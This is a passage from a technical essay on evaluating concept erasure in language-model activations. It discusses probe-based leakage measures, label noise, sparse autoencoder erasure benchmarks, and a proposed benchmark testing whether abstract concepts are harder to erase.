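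With 1,000 test examples per concept, even the gap between 20% and 32% could be due to chance, because the standard error of the difference is about 7 points. The standard error falls to a little over 2 points with 10,000 examples per concept.

Accuracy can also miss information. In the earlier example of sarcasm as praise for something bad, R after *LEACE* would be zero if calculated from accuracy, but 38% if calculated from the number of bits that remained. Calculating R from log loss, using the information measure from the opening section, avoids this problem.

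### Other differences between concepts

Random errors in the test labels make raw leakage look smaller. If a share q of the labels is wrong at random, a probe that is right with probability a agrees with the label with probability a(1 − q) + (1 − a)q, so its lead over chance shrinks from a − ½ to (1 − 2q)(a − ½). If 10% of the gender labels were wrong, the probe's accuracies of 99% and 60% would appear as 89.2% and 58%. Raw leakage would fall from 10 points to 8, but R would stay at 20% because the factor 1 − 2q cancels.

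The effect of label noise cancels out only if the errors are random, and people probably mislabel subtle sarcasm more often than obvious sarcasm. Having several people label every test example reduces the errors. Researchers can also flip gender labels at random until they are as unreliable as the sarcasm labels, then repeat the erasure. If gender then leaves as much leakage as sarcasm, label noise is enough to explain the original difference between them.

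Cue words are harder to remove. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, tried to avoid them when building data sets for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They used short passages from old books as templates and had GPT-4o write two new passages from each, one with the concept and one without. They then had a language model label the new passages and kept only pairs with opposite labels. In one pair, the ambitious version is "I aim to reach a million followers this year," and the other is "I need the followers to see this."

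Even so, a probe detected ambition with 87% accuracy from the average of the token vectors that enter Llama-3-8B's first layer. The model has not yet combined any words at that point, so the probe could predict most of the labels from vocabulary alone. Benchmark designers can run the same check, then either discard the pairs that such a probe classifies correctly or record the probe's accuracy as a property of the concept.

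Text length can affect the results because a long text can dilute a concept. Abdelwahab and colleagues made stories of 32 sentences in which only two sentences expressed ambition. A probe's output rose and fell with the concept when the probe used the vector of the latest word, but not when it used the average vector of all words so far. Length can also affect side effects. Billa suggests that removing one direction disturbs pairs of sentences more than single sentences, which could explain some of the damage from erasing entailment. A test can avoid these problems by using texts of similar length for every concept and taking vectors from the same position.

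A probe can give misleading results if its capacity, meaning how complicated a pattern it can learn, is too high or too low. A large probe may memorise its training examples, while a small one may miss information that an eraser left behind. Abdelwahab and colleagues tested for memorisation by reducing the ambition probe to 40 weights. It still scored at least 75% in the three layers they tested, and probes trained on random labels scored only about 50% on the real ones. Testing for missed information requires a series of increasingly powerful probes, with enough training data for the largest.

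The number of training examples also affects erasure, because the eraser uses them to estimate what distinguishes the classes. The envy data set has 15,350 examples and the investigation data set has 8,296, so a comparison should use the same number from each. Repeating the erasure with half the data would show whether adding examples still reduces the leakage.

### Correlations, classes and layers

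A concept will seem harder to erase if its controls are closely correlated with it, as with "attractive" in the CelebA photographs. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, dealt with such correlations by discarding examples. They edited BERT's representation of whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, while trying to preserve the number of another noun, such as "keys" in "the boy with the keys". To evaluate the edits, they trained probes on a subset of examples in which the two properties were independent, and kept this subset separate from the examples used to make the edits. If every concept in a benchmark has the same correlation with its controls, that correlation can't explain differences between the concepts.

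Canby and colleagues also correct for the number of labels. They define the completeness of an erasure as

$$c \;=\; 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,\delta(\hat P,\,U).$$

Here k is the number of labels, P̂ contains the probabilities a probe gives them after the edit, and U gives every label the same probability. The distance δ is half the sum of the absolute differences between P̂ and U. A fully confident probe is 0.5 away from U with two labels and 0.9 away with ten, and the correction makes completeness zero in both cases. If some labels are more common than others, their frequencies should replace U. A benchmark can avoid these differences between concepts by turning each one into a yes-or-no question with balanced answers. LEACE then also removes one direction for every concept.

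The choice of layer can change the ranking of methods. Canby and colleagues scored edits by combining completeness with how little the edit affected the other noun's number. Nonlinear edits that changed singular to plural, or the reverse, scored best in BERT's first nine layers, and a linear edit of the same kind scored best in the last three. Two concepts may likewise be easiest to erase at different layers, so a fair comparison tests every layer and reports both the average result and the result at the layer where each concept was most detectable.

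Their results for erasure itself are less useful here because they judged it with probes trained on unedited vectors. INLP and R-LACE had completeness scores of only about 0.3 in the final layer, but Canby and colleagues suggest that these probes may respond unpredictably to vectors in which a noun is neither singular nor plural. The probes suit their question of what an existing model can use, but measuring leakage requires probes trained on the edited vectors.

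### Erasure tests for sparse autoencoders

Two existing tests already score targeted erasure, although their purpose is to compare sparse autoencoders. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, introduced both. In spurious correlation removal (SCR), a linear classifier learns to separate professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it can rely on gender. The test then deletes the autoencoder features most closely tied to gender and measures the classifier's accuracy on data with every combination of gender and profession. The score is

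$$S \;=\; \frac{A_{\text{edited}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{biased}}},$$

where A_ideal is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. If deleting the features raises accuracy from 60% to 80%, and the ideal classifier reaches 95%, S is 20/35, or 57%. Like R, this score allows for different starting points.

The other test, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), doesn't need such a bias. It trains one probe for each of several related classes, such as professions, then deletes the features most relevant to one class. The score is the accuracy lost by that class's probe minus the average accuracy lost by the others. If the nurse probe loses 30 points of accuracy and the other probes lose 5 each, the score is about 25.

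In some versions, a language model first judged which features were related to gender or profession. Its agreement with human labels was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is modest even for gender, and the model might do worse at judging which features are related to sarcasm.

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) included both tests in a larger benchmark and ran it on more than 200 autoencoders, deleting 5 to 500 features at a time. Results on tests with labelled concepts differed substantially between Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. The researchers think this is because the smaller model represents professions and demographic traits more weakly, which would be another example of the problem with barely detectable concepts. They also point out that these tests cover only concepts with reliable labels. This limit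 excludes many of the abstract concepts most relevant to this question.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found more basic faults. With 500 features deleted, scores on both tests fell as the autoencoders were trained, as if training made them worse. Chanin also built a perfect autoencoder for artificial data with known features. With ten features deleted, SCR ranked it below 11 of 35 trained autoencoders, and TPP scores had almost no correlation with how closely the trained autoencoders matched the true features. Some scores were also very noisy. When TPP was repeated on the same autoencoder with 50 features deleted, the standard deviation of the scores was 23% of their average.

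Chanin advises against using either SCR or TPP. The faults concern how the tests rank autoencoders and might not apply to comparisons between concepts, but they are a good reason to try a benchmark first on a case with a known answer. Neither test trains a new probe after deleting features, so neither measures leakage as defined here.

### Concepts that a model is told to avoid

A model's output is not a reliable test of erasure, though checking it would be simpler than training probes. Experiments with ordinary instructions show why. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts such as "Describe an arctic environment", sometimes adding an instruction not to mention white bears. The title refers to a psychology experiment in which people struggled to avoid thinking of a white bear.

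The study trained probes on ordinary sentences to detect each of 17 concepts, including violence, privacy and religion. Their average AUC on new examples was 0.86. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a text with the concept higher than one without it. The 0.86 average measures the probes' general quality, not how well they detected concepts the model had been told to avoid.

Ramnauth and Scassellati compared the probes' scores under different instructions. For vectors from the last token, the difference was largest at layer 3, where the average score was 0.39 when the prompt didn't mention the concept and 0.67 when it told the model to avoid the concept. Yet none of the answers analysed under that instruction named the concept, compared with 48.3% when the prompt asked for it, so a concept's absence from the output doesn't prove that it has been erased.

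This result is partly unsurprising, since an instruction not to mention white bears contains the words "white bears". Telling the model to avoid "a large white mammal living in arctic regions" still gave a score of 0.60, but that description also contains many related words. Across the three models tested, concepts were easiest to detect when the model was asked for them, harder when it was told indirectly to avoid them, and hardest when the prompt left them out. The experiment didn't use an eraser, so it can't show how much of a concept would remain after an edit.

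### A benchmark for abstractness

A direct test needs concepts that differ in one sense of abstractness but are similar in the others. The invented examples below are arranged by concreteness, height in a taxonomy and distance from the wording.

| Concept | Concreteness | Height in a taxonomy | Close to the wording | Far from the wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | high | low | "The dog slept by the door." | "He barked at the postman and wagged his tail." |
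| Animal | high | high | "An animal slept by the door." | "It had eaten the seeds and flown away." |
| Envy | low | low | "Her promotion filled him with envy." | "After her promotion, he stopped returning her calls." |
| Emotion | low | high | "He was overcome with emotion." | "Her hands shook as she opened the letter." |

People would rate each concept's concreteness from a definition and examples, because a word on its own can be ambiguous. Distance could be measured by how much text people need to read before they label an example correctly.

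The number of concepts matters more than the number of texts. Henry's correlation between abstractness and the width of a concept's zone was about 0.3. If the true correlation between abstractness and normalised leakage were also 0.3, a test would need about 85 concepts to have an 80% chance of detecting it. For a correlation of 0.5, it would need about 29.

Each concept needs minimal pairs, such as the same remark made in a storm and on a sunny day. Three people should label every test text without knowing the intended answer, and reject pairs that also differ in topic or tone. Labelling 1,000 test pairs for each of 85 concepts would take 510,000 judgements, about half as many as Brysbaert and colleagues collected for their concreteness ratings.

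The texts should come from two domains, such as news and conversation, because an eraser may remove only the habits of one kind of writing. Abdelwahab and colleagues acknowledge that their training and test passages came from the same process, so their probes' accuracy may not carry over to other text. For every concept, model and layer, the test would then run as follows:

1. Fit at least two erasers, including a nonlinear one, to the same number of news examples.
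2. On separate validation data, choose the setting that erases the most while costing the control concepts no more than 5% of their lead over chance. If no setting qualifies, leave the vectors unedited and record R as 100%, so that difficult concepts don't drop out of the average.
3. Rescale the edited vectors and train new probes on them, from linear probes to kernel classifiers and neural networks with two and four layers. Use validation data to choose the probe that recovers the most information, and calculate R from its loss on the test data.
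4. Apply the unchanged eraser to the conversations, train new probes there, and calculate R again.
5. Repeat the test with random directions, matching both the number of directions and the size of the edit. If a random edit lowers R as much, the eraser's apparent success is only general damage.

The controls should include close neighbours of each target as well as a common set for all concepts. *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that evaluations increasingly cover neighbouring concepts, along with paraphrases, combinations of concepts, and changes of style or context.

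Chanin's audit suggests a way to check the benchmark itself. The check adds one number to every vector, set to 1 for a random half of the texts and 0 for the rest. Deleting that number perfectly erases that difference between the two halves, so the benchmark should give the edited vectors the best possible score and the unedited vectors the worst.

### What would confirm or refute the hypothesis

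A regression can then estimate how normalised leakage depends on abstractness. For concept c in model m, it takes the form

$$R_{cm} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 C_c + \beta_2 T_c + \beta_3 D_c + \gamma^{\top} X_{cm} + u_c + v_m + e_{cm}.$$

C, T and D measure the three senses of abstractness (lack of concreteness, height in a taxonomy and distance from the wording), each scaled from 0 for the least abstract concept to 1 for the most. X contains the differences that the design could not remove, such as accuracy before erasure, disagreement over labels and correlations with other concepts. The terms u and v allow for whatever makes a particular concept or model unusual, and e is the remaining error. Without u, tests of 85 concepts in ten models would wrongly count as 850 independent results.

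The accuracy of a probe that sees only vocabulary measures how well cue words predict a concept. This is almost the opposite of the concept's distance from the wording, so including it in X could hide a real effect of distance. The regression should include this accuracy when testing concreteness or taxonomy, but not when testing distance.

The researchers should decide in advance how large an effect would be meaningful. Suppose they choose a difference of 20 percentage points in R between the least and most abstract concepts. If R has a standard deviation of 20 points across concepts, and abstractness is spread evenly, testing 85 concepts would estimate that difference to within about 15 points either way. Controlling for the confounds would widen the range somewhat.

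For each sense of abstractness, the results would confirm the hypothesis if the estimated effect were at least 20 points and its 95% confidence interval lay above zero, in both domains and with both erasers. They would refute it if the whole interval lay below 20 points in each case. Any other result would be inconclusive. The results could differ between the three senses. For example, distance from the wording could have a large effect and concreteness none.

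The researchers should also run the regression without X. If abstract concepts leave more leakage in that version, but the effect disappears once X includes correlations with other concepts, then abstract concepts would be harder to erase in practice because they are entangled with other concepts. That would refute the claim that abstractness adds a difficulty of its own, though abstractness might still cause the entanglement.
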